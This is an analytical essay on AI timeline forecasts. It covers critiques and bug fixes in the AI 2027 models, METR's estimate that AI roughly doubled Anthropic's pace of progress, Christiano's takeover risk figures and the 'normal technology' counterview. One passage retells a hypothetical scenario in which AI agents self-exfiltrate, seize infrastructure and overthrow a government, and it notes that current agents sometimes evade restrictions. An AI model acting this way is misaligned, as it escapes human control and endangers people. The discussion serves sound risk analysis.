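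Another of titotal's findings exposed a mistake in the model's multiplier for how much AI speeds up research. The multiplier rose from 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 with a superhuman coder. Projected back a few years, it fell below 1, implying that AI had slowed research down. The code calculated the halfway value as √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the formula only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The error made AI's speedup in the intermediate years much larger than he intended, and correcting it moved the median forecast nine months later.

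The group's preferred model was supposed to start from a forecast of when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters had fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation instead used dates they entered themselves, and Jurkovic's were mostly earlier than the curve implied. The AI Futures Project says the curve informed those estimates and that the write-up should have made this clearer. It also concedes that the step had little point and was partly the result of a rushed deadline.

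A graph that the group had shared widely was a simplified illustration, not the output of either model. The group later found a bug that made the graph's curve too steep in 2025. Kokotajlo and Alexander had pointed out on social media that new AI systems were landing on this curve. Since the real model predicted slower growth in 2025, those systems were ahead of it. The group says it therefore understated its case. This is correct, but readers who judged the model by how well the graph fitted the data were relying on a curve the model had not produced.

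### Six curves through eleven points

The deeper objection was that very different curves fit METR's only 11 data points about equally well. To show this, titotal drew six. METR's own trend, a steady doubling about every seven months, reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. Another curve levelled off at ten hours and never reached either. The two steepest crossed both thresholds by the end of 2026, and one of these was the model's own accelerating curve with Jurkovic's settings.

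Later results narrow the choice somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and Mythos reached three hours by April 2026. That is 3.6 doublings in about 14 months, or one every 3.9 months. At METR's old long-run trend of seven months per doubling, the same growth would have taken over two years, so that trend was too slow. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the steady version predicts 16 months and the accelerating version 14. The difference is too small to show which version is right, especially as METR changed its set of tasks in between and Mythos was unusually strong for its date.

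### What the authors changed

The AI Futures Project paid the critics titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each. With Lifland's settings, correcting all the problems they had found, and some smaller ones the group noticed itself, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

| Criticism | What the group did |
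|---|---|
| The research multiplier fell below 1 in the past | Fixed the bug, which moved the median nine months later |
| The RE-Bench curve never entered the simulation | Clarified the write-up, then dropped RE-Bench from its next model |
| The public graph did not come from the model | Published a new version with real model runs beside the old curve |
| One argument for accelerating growth pointed the other way | Agreed to remove it |
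| The model gave accelerating growth too much weight | Disagreed, and later decided that 45% had been too low |
| The model had too many parts for so little data | Accepted that simpler is better, but kept factors it thought important |

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz praised the critique's quality and its author for checking it with Lifland before publication. He also said that the critique sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data and that the word "bad" in its title was unnecessary. Another forum reply, *The practical value of flawed models*, called the critique "phenomenal". The reply's author had tried the simulation and set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious.

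The two sides also disagreed about what such a model is for. titotal was less worried about rough models than about people basing life decisions on them, and recommended plans that would work however AI turned out. Lifland replied that people can't avoid betting on the future of AI. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades, is making such a bet even if they refuse to put a number on it. Lifland is right, but a much less precise forecast than AI 2027's would be enough for that decision. A student can act on a rough 10% chance that AI will upend the profession before they graduate, without knowing whether the median forecast is 2028 or 2032.

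### The December 2025 model

At the end of December 2025 the group replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, which is reached when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

The model covers three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it comes to match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI does all the research, and progress depends on whether its taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

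With Lifland's settings, the model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had. The group attributed about two years of the five-year figure to expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns to research. Updated estimates of time horizons and related inputs added roughly a year, as did expecting slower growth in computing power and staff. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need added the last year.

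The group acknowledged that better modelling had changed its views more than developments in AI since the original forecast. Readers of that forecast could not have foreseen this, because its ranges mostly covered uncertainty about the inputs, not about whether the equations were right.

The forecast speed of the final stage also changed. In the 2025 model, each doubling of research speed after full automation took about 70% as long as the one before, which produced an explosion. In the new model's median case, when better research taste alone drove the speedup, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. The doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, so the group still considered an explosion possible, but it no longer treated one as the central case unless something besides research taste contributed.

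The new model drew the same objection as the old one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the new model, compared with eight in the simpler model it proposes. Changing just one of the 33, the rate at which doublings get easier or harder, can move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

### The "delayed" apocalypse

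Newspapers covered the new model within days. The Irish Examiner ran a Guardian story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The technology site TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

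In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group objected to articles that implied it had been confident about 2027. Several articles compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerates the change. Several also presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, but the site was showing results for Lifland's more cautious settings. The group wrote to each publication, and the only one that replied said there was nothing wrong with its article.

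Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, by which he means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task, had moved from 2028 to December 2030. Lifland's median had moved from 2031 to January 2035. The journalists were therefore right that the forecasts had slipped by years, but wrong about the original dates. The group admitted that it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default.

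Both men had brought their forecasts forward before pushing them back. Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median of about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020, and 2027 by the end of 2022, after he joined OpenAI. Lifland's forecast moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. The delay of two to four years is small compared with these shifts of 30 or 40 years.

### Grading the first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each of the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with what happened. In February 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. A note added in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

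The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, well short of the 85% that AI 2027 had predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph that titotal had complained about, so using that graph would have made an accurate prediction look wrong.

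The scenario's rapid takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would run from around December 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would begin around August 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they revised the 65% estimate to a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

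The result is 58% to 66% when averaged over categories and 75% to 84% when every prediction counts equally. The second range is higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The forecasters preferred the first method, which gives them a lower score. They also published all their grades in a spreadsheet, so outsiders can check them.

Measures of pace leave out predicted events that don't happen. In the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring chips a high priority. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported no sign of this by August 2026. The scenario's politics depend heavily on a race with China, so the miss weakens the case for its endings more than the case for its dates.

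### FutureSearch changes its mind

Forecasters at the company FutureSearch were the most cautious contributors to the original timeline forecast. They thought research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention would delay superhuman coders until 2032. In April 2026 one of them wrote in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* that the story had once seemed far-fetched but now had an unnerving number of parallels with real events.

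The closest parallel is hacking. In the scenario, an AI trained to write code becomes a good hacker as a side effect. Anthropic reported the same of Mythos, which found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A company in the scenario also keeps a dangerous model to itself in January 2027, and Anthropic restricted Mythos to about 40 organisations nine months earlier.

Other parallels are looser. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of its terms. Both involve politics and safety, but many other events could fit the same passage. The FutureSearch writer acknowledges that a story is hard to score for accuracy and notes that China had done little.

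After listing these parallels, the writer moved the forecast only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031. This seems about right. A model that can hack and a government dispute with the model's maker confirm early parts of the scenario, but they are weak evidence that AI will soon take over research, the step that leads to superintelligence in the scenario.

### Back to shorter timelines

By then the main forecasters had reversed direction and shortened their timelines. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the reason was a revised measurement in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. On the new set, horizons since 2023 had doubled every 131 days, compared with 165 on the old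 one. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the steady-growth table above, the two changes together move the date from April 2031 to mid-2029, and three quarters of that shift comes from the faster doubling. The lower requirement is harder to defend. A strong new model suggests that AI is closer to meeting the requirement, but the horizon measurement already includes that progress, so lowering the requirement too risks counting it twice. The reduction makes sense only if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured horizon suggested.

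In August the group reduced its reliance on time horizons because, it said, nobody knew what horizon full automation required, and disagreement about accelerating growth led to vastly different dates. It instead gave the most weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers in the leading companies. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the new method tracks the speed-up minus 1. The same subtraction had fixed the bug in the 2025 model.

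Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working twice as fast with AI as without it, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

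The target is easier to estimate than a time horizon. The group's full model put it at 32 instead of 20, which would delay the date by less than four months. The present value is harder to estimate. Anthropic's April survey reported a fourfold gain, and if that doubles every 3.5 months, the group's adjusted estimate from the company's surveys, the date is May 2027. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 and doubling every five months gives May 2029. The August method therefore shifts the main uncertainty from the target to the present value, which better studies could settle.

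The group also used a third method, based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found mildly encouraging. But the same people had chosen the inputs for each method, and they admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen ones that fit their existing views.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
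| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's August date was earlier than his original one, though for a slightly easier milestone. It was 15 months away when he made the forecast, compared with almost four years for his January forecast. Lifland, using the same model, gave a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029. The model also began to account for the time companies need to train each improved AI, the limit that Ord had stressed, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

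In August the group began stating clearly that its dates apply only if AI advances as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. The group hopes that AI will advance more slowly than that. In July it had published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which Axios describes as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries.

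## METR's assessment of Anthropic and the forecasts that followed it

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecast dates depended mostly on how much AI was already speeding up work inside the leading companies, and estimates of that speedup ranged from almost nothing to fourfold. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was now the main reason. Several well-known forecasters changed their dates within two weeks.

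### Eleven weeks inside the company

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff, spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

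Anthropic could remove anything from the report that was not already public, but METR kept the right to say when this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material, which they did. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the details could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it, so even the full report might not have settled the matter.

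### Two years of progress in one

Most of the evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
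| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The main figure means that Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The bottom of the wider range implies hardly any acceleration. METR suggests two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look bigger, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

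Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement) that the unreleased models rule out a reading that the released models alone allow, in which progress jumped once when Mythos appeared and kept the same pace before and after. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. Whether progress jumped or sped up matters for forecasts, because a jump may not carry on into the next year as a faster pace does. dprkay also suspected that two of the unreleased models were versions of released ones, since they have the same dates and nearly the same scores. If so, the chart contains less independent evidence than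 the number of points suggests.

The index covers what METR calls well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much. Greenblatt had found the same divide in the spring between easily checked software and research, and a machine that replaces human researchers has to be good at both.

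### How much of it AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, and it confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation. Cotra, who was not on the project and had not seen the unredacted report, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing so much of it to AI.

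The best alternative explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. After METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out there that the ECI scores of OpenAI's models had also begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody credits OpenAI's speedup to AI agents, which were not good enough in 2024 to help much with research. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

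Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. In April its researchers found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. The alternative would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since OpenAI's faster growth was already part of the earlier period.

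METR's published answer is that AI has kept the pace high, whatever started it. But OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024 without much help from agents, so a year of steady fast progress does not by itself show that AI is the cause. Future scores should better distinguish the two explanations. If a new training method doubled the pace, scores should keep rising in a straight line, but if AI is speeding up research, the line should get steeper as models improve.

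METR found no shortage of computing power or data that would stop the acceleration, but this is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. According to Chan and Huamani, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

### Just under a factor of two

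METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August, when the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

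Anthropic's safety policy uses 2 as a threshold, but nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so "not yet" gave readers the false impression that the threshold was some way off. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed a previous risk report and accepted that the risk from automated research was very low, though it thought Anthropic's own evidence, including a staff survey, would not have been enough to show this.

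*Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) rightly warns that a company about to sell shares gains by appearing to accelerate, and Anthropic decided which evidence the public saw. But METR found that the public August report had understated the acceleration, whereas a company trying to impress investors would be expected to overstate it.

### From a doubling to a 1.7-fold effect

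Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. One way to get this figure is to attribute 80% of the doubling in pace to AI on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Applying the same 80% to the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4.

Less than three months earlier, the group had run its model with each forecaster's settings. Even with Kokotajlo's, which gave the earliest dates, the chance that AI's effect on progress would reach 1.7 by November 2026 was under 4%. The group now calculated that this effect was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

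A company does not get a 1.7-fold effect by making its staff 1.7 times as productive. Cotra explains why:

1. Overall progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. AI mainly speeds up the algorithms, so they have to improve by more than the overall figure.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need chips. If the two matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the amount of work. Tripling it takes nine times the work.
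3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work.

If algorithms normally supply half of all progress and their speed-up is x, then progress at 1.7 times the normal speed requires 0.5 + 0.5x = 1.7, so x is 2.4. Squaring that gives 5.8, so AI would have to make researchers almost six times as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra calculates that doubling the speed of progress would require making researchers four to nine times as productive, or perhaps ten times after several months of using up the easy ideas. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. Hiring more researchers would not have the same effect, because ten people do not get ten times as much done per hour as one person.

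Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which Cotra thinks matches her estimate surprisingly well. But squaring makes the calculation very sensitive to METR's figure. If AI multiplies overall progress by only 1.2, the calculation gives a twofold gain in productivity, which is what Kokotajlo had estimated for engineers in August. If the figure is 2.4, the gain is more than fourteenfold. The low end of METR's range would therefore hardly have surprised the forecasters, so their change of mind depends on the central estimate being about right.

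### The extrapolations and their dates

Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the inputs |
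| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up software research | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of an explosion driven by software alone | Some time in 2027 |
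| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| The same, but also with a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall within a year of each other, but the methods share inputs, and the choice of curve can matter as much as the data. Anthropic's figures for the share of research work that AI completes on its own are 1% for March 2026 and 26% for August. A straight line through these figures reaches 100% in November 2027. A logistic curve, the usual S-shape for a share that starts near zero and levels off near 100%, reaches 99% in April 2027. Neither curve allows for the last tasks being much harder than the ones AI has already taken over.

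The February date is the least convincing. It comes from keeping the few simulations that match METR's estimate and discarding the rest, which amounts to accepting the estimate as true. A forecaster who starts from a 4% chance that AI's effect was at least 1.7 would need evidence 24 times as likely if that were true as if it were false to reach even odds. METR's report is probably weaker evidence than that, since METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. The forecasters could fairly reply that the model's 4% was a mistake. But they looked for the reason the model had been wrong and reached no firm conclusion, so it is odd to rely on the same model for the earliest date in the list.

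In their own forecasts, all the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given the AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Both new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though the authors urge companies and governments to do so. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think that companies do not know how to make such an AI safe and that China could probably steal the method for training it. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

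### Christiano on the next year

Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and formerly led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, reached a similar view of the danger. He had just joined OpenAI's board but said he was speaking only for himself. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview from 16 November, he said there was "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months" that AI would take over. He put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

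He also gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would exist within a year if development did not slow. Assuming a takeover within the year requires superintelligence, his figures imply at least a 30% chance of one if superintelligence arrives in that time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as expecting a 50% chance of disaster if companies press on as fast as they can, but that figure is not limited to one year.

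*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) retells a scenario in which a group of AI agents working inside a company gains control of it and copies itself outside. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the American government. Current AI agents sometimes get around restrictions, but no one has seen them do anything close to this, and AI would have to become far more capable first.

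Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He argues for stopping now because stopping later may not work. If a company built a dangerous superintelligence and held it back, spies could still steal the model or the methods behind it, which would put the company under pressure to carry on. This argument requires only a modest chance of superintelligence within a year, so errors in METR's estimate would weaken it less than they would weaken a forecast that superintelligence will probably arrive in 2027.

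### Patel's change of mind

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had changed his forecast three days before. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. That is a lower bar than usual and close to the AI Futures Project's definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI. His forecast is more cautious than the project's forecast for that milestone.

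Patel reasons from fields where a computer can check the answer, above all mathematics, in which AI had advanced very quickly. He thinks AI will advance similarly in AI research, that it may match the best human researchers within a couple of years or even a couple of months, and that automated research will then produce a great deal of progress in a single year. The step from mathematics to AI research is doubtful because a proof checker can reject a bad proof quickly, while testing an idea for training a large model may take weeks and a lot of computing power.

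Before this change, Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's weak ability to learn made it much less productive than people assumed, and he still holds that view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and has seen nothing like what the essay describes. Patel replies that people who think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work are "totally wrong". He expects AI research to be automated first, and its products to then be able to do the other work.

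He also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. The question also applies to the AI Futures Project, which had used AI companies' revenue as one of its three methods in August. None of the extrapolations in the table above uses revenue. Slower revenue growth does not rule out faster research, because customers take time to adopt new models, but it is a reason to lengthen a forecast a little.

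### Reception

Mowshowitz thought the new forecasts went slightly too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, but if there is no slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He advises against any plan that depends on whether the decisive events come in 2027.

Mowshowitz argues that nobody needed to wait for METR, because six weeks before its report Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's figure should have changed people's views, but waiting for METR was not foolish. Outsiders had little way to check that figure, and METR's evaluators went in and found a speed-up although, by his account, they had not expected much of one.

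Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's update, called the public evidence inadequate. The concession is notable because the update uses that evidence to support its call for an industry-wide pause. Inadequate public evidence can also be an argument for the pause, if the companies know that progress is dangerously fast and the public cannot find out.

Others moved less. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo agreed that either probability was high enough to need a serious plan, which suggests that their disagreement about dates matters less for policy than it seems to. Erdil also made checkable predictions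 for 2027, including that AI will beat any game sold on the online store Steam and that robots will fold laundry at about human speed.

### How much the report can bear

The November forecasts are only partly independent, so treating them as five separate confirmations would count much of the same evidence several times. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest single source, and Patel cites it before his more speculative arguments. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's essay before she published it, and Larsen helped Patel research and write his. Häggström shortened his timelines further after hearing Christiano.

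METR's report is good evidence that Anthropic's models improved unusually fast on benchmarks in the year to October 2026. It is weaker evidence that AI caused most of the improvement, because the reasons are hidden and reasoning training could explain much of it. Whether the acceleration will reinforce itself is even less certain, and the earliest forecast dates depend on that. The public version omits METR's analysis of what might stop it, and a single year of scores cannot show whether the trend is straight or starting to curve upwards.

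The report covers only one company, but this is a smaller problem than it sounds. An intelligence explosion could begin at a single company, so a forecast of when the first will happen can reasonably be based on whichever company is moving fastest. The narrow coverage is a serious problem only if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was catching up, because its pace would then be weak evidence of how fast the leader can go.

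On the public evidence, Mowshowitz's "under 50%" for 2027 is easier to defend than the AI Futures Project's "likely", though the two are not far apart. People who had given 2027 almost no chance should have raised their estimates considerably. Mowshowitz also backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Legislators could then examine the missing evidence without necessarily sharing it with the company's rivals.

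## The opposing forecast: AI as a normal technology

Forecasters who expect AI to outdo human researchers in 2027 mostly expect the rest of the world to change soon afterwards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect that change to take decades. They explain their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, the same month AI 2027 came out.

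Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor, and Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. They reject the idea that AI is a separate species that decides its own future. They call their forecast the "median outcome" but attach no probabilities to it, so readers can't tell whether they would give a much faster transformation a 2% chance or a 40% chance.

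### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new AI method affects the economy only after several further stages, each with its own speed limit. The examples below come from slides Narayanan prepared for the World Bank.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a method | Large language models | Some abilities need experience from use in the real world |
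| Building products | An AI code editor | Products must be reliable and fit into existing systems |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and regulations forbid some uses |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations have to change how they work |

In July 2026 Narayanan presented new evidence about reliability in a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026) explains that his team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

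A score of 70% can describe two very different systems. If an AI agent always succeeds at the same 70 tasks out of 100, a company can use it for those 70. If it has a 30% chance of failing at any task on any attempt, it will get only about 17 of the 100 right five times in a row (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks his team looked at distinguished between these two kinds of system.

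He also argues that faster coding does not make software engineers much faster overall, because they still have to decide what to build and then test, deliver and maintain it. He estimates that coding was about a third of the work. If AI makes that third ten times as fast, the whole job takes 2/3 + 1/30, or 70%, of the time it used to, so the engineer works 1.43 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the engineer would work only 1.5 times as fast.

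Kokotajlo's August estimate of a twofold speed-up at the leading companies is above that ceiling. If he is right, either coding is a larger share of the work at those companies or AI is also speeding up the rest of it. METR's much lower figures are consistent with Narayanan's account.

Narayanan thinks today's models could transform the economy even without further improvement, once people had spent a couple of decades removing the obstacles to using them. Better models would therefore do little to bring the date forward. A stock-market crash wouldn't refute him either. In the Capitalisn't episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI With Arvind Narayanan*, he said that a bubble could burst and useful deployment could still follow over about the same period, as happened after the dot-com crash.

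### Why they doubt "superintelligence"

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Narayanan argues this more fully in his keynote, where he separates four achievements that forecasters often treat as one: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He says none of them implies any of the others.

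Self-improvement can mean very different things. A language model that suggests small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the best ones is doing what simpler software has done for years. Replacing the hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world whose ideas contribute to AI would be a much bigger step. Even an AI that did replace them could not cure cancer by thinking alone, because testing a treatment on patients can take 10 to 15 years.

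Narayanan adds that some tasks have limits no intelligence can overcome. The atmosphere is chaotic, so nobody will predict the exact weather a year ahead, and he thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this. In most other tasks, he says, knowledge and tools limit people more than biology does. AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people more capable, and AI on its own has to compete with people who use AI.

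The limit on predicting the weather applies to both people and machines, so it is weak evidence about how the two compare. A machine could be far better than people at research or persuasion and still be unable to forecast next year's storms. The argument about tools is stronger, but it holds only while the person contributes something. A strong chess player working with a computer could once beat the computer alone, but the best programs now gain little or nothing from human help.

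*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, supports part of Narayanan's case by rejecting the idea that intelligence falls on a single scale. But on its account, failing at something easy is a weak reason to dismiss an AI, because a system with outstanding general intelligence could still make silly mistakes. The account equally weakens the case for extrapolating from an AI's best test score, since a brilliant result doesn't show broad ability.

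### What they changed in 2026

"AI as Normal Technology" rejected a sudden takeoff and said little about what would follow one. In the keynote, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes the companies' plans for it seriously and thinks they can achieve it in the laboratory, though he is "not particularly losing sleep over it". The forecast for jobs and the economy has not changed, but it now explicitly makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, the central event in AI 2027.

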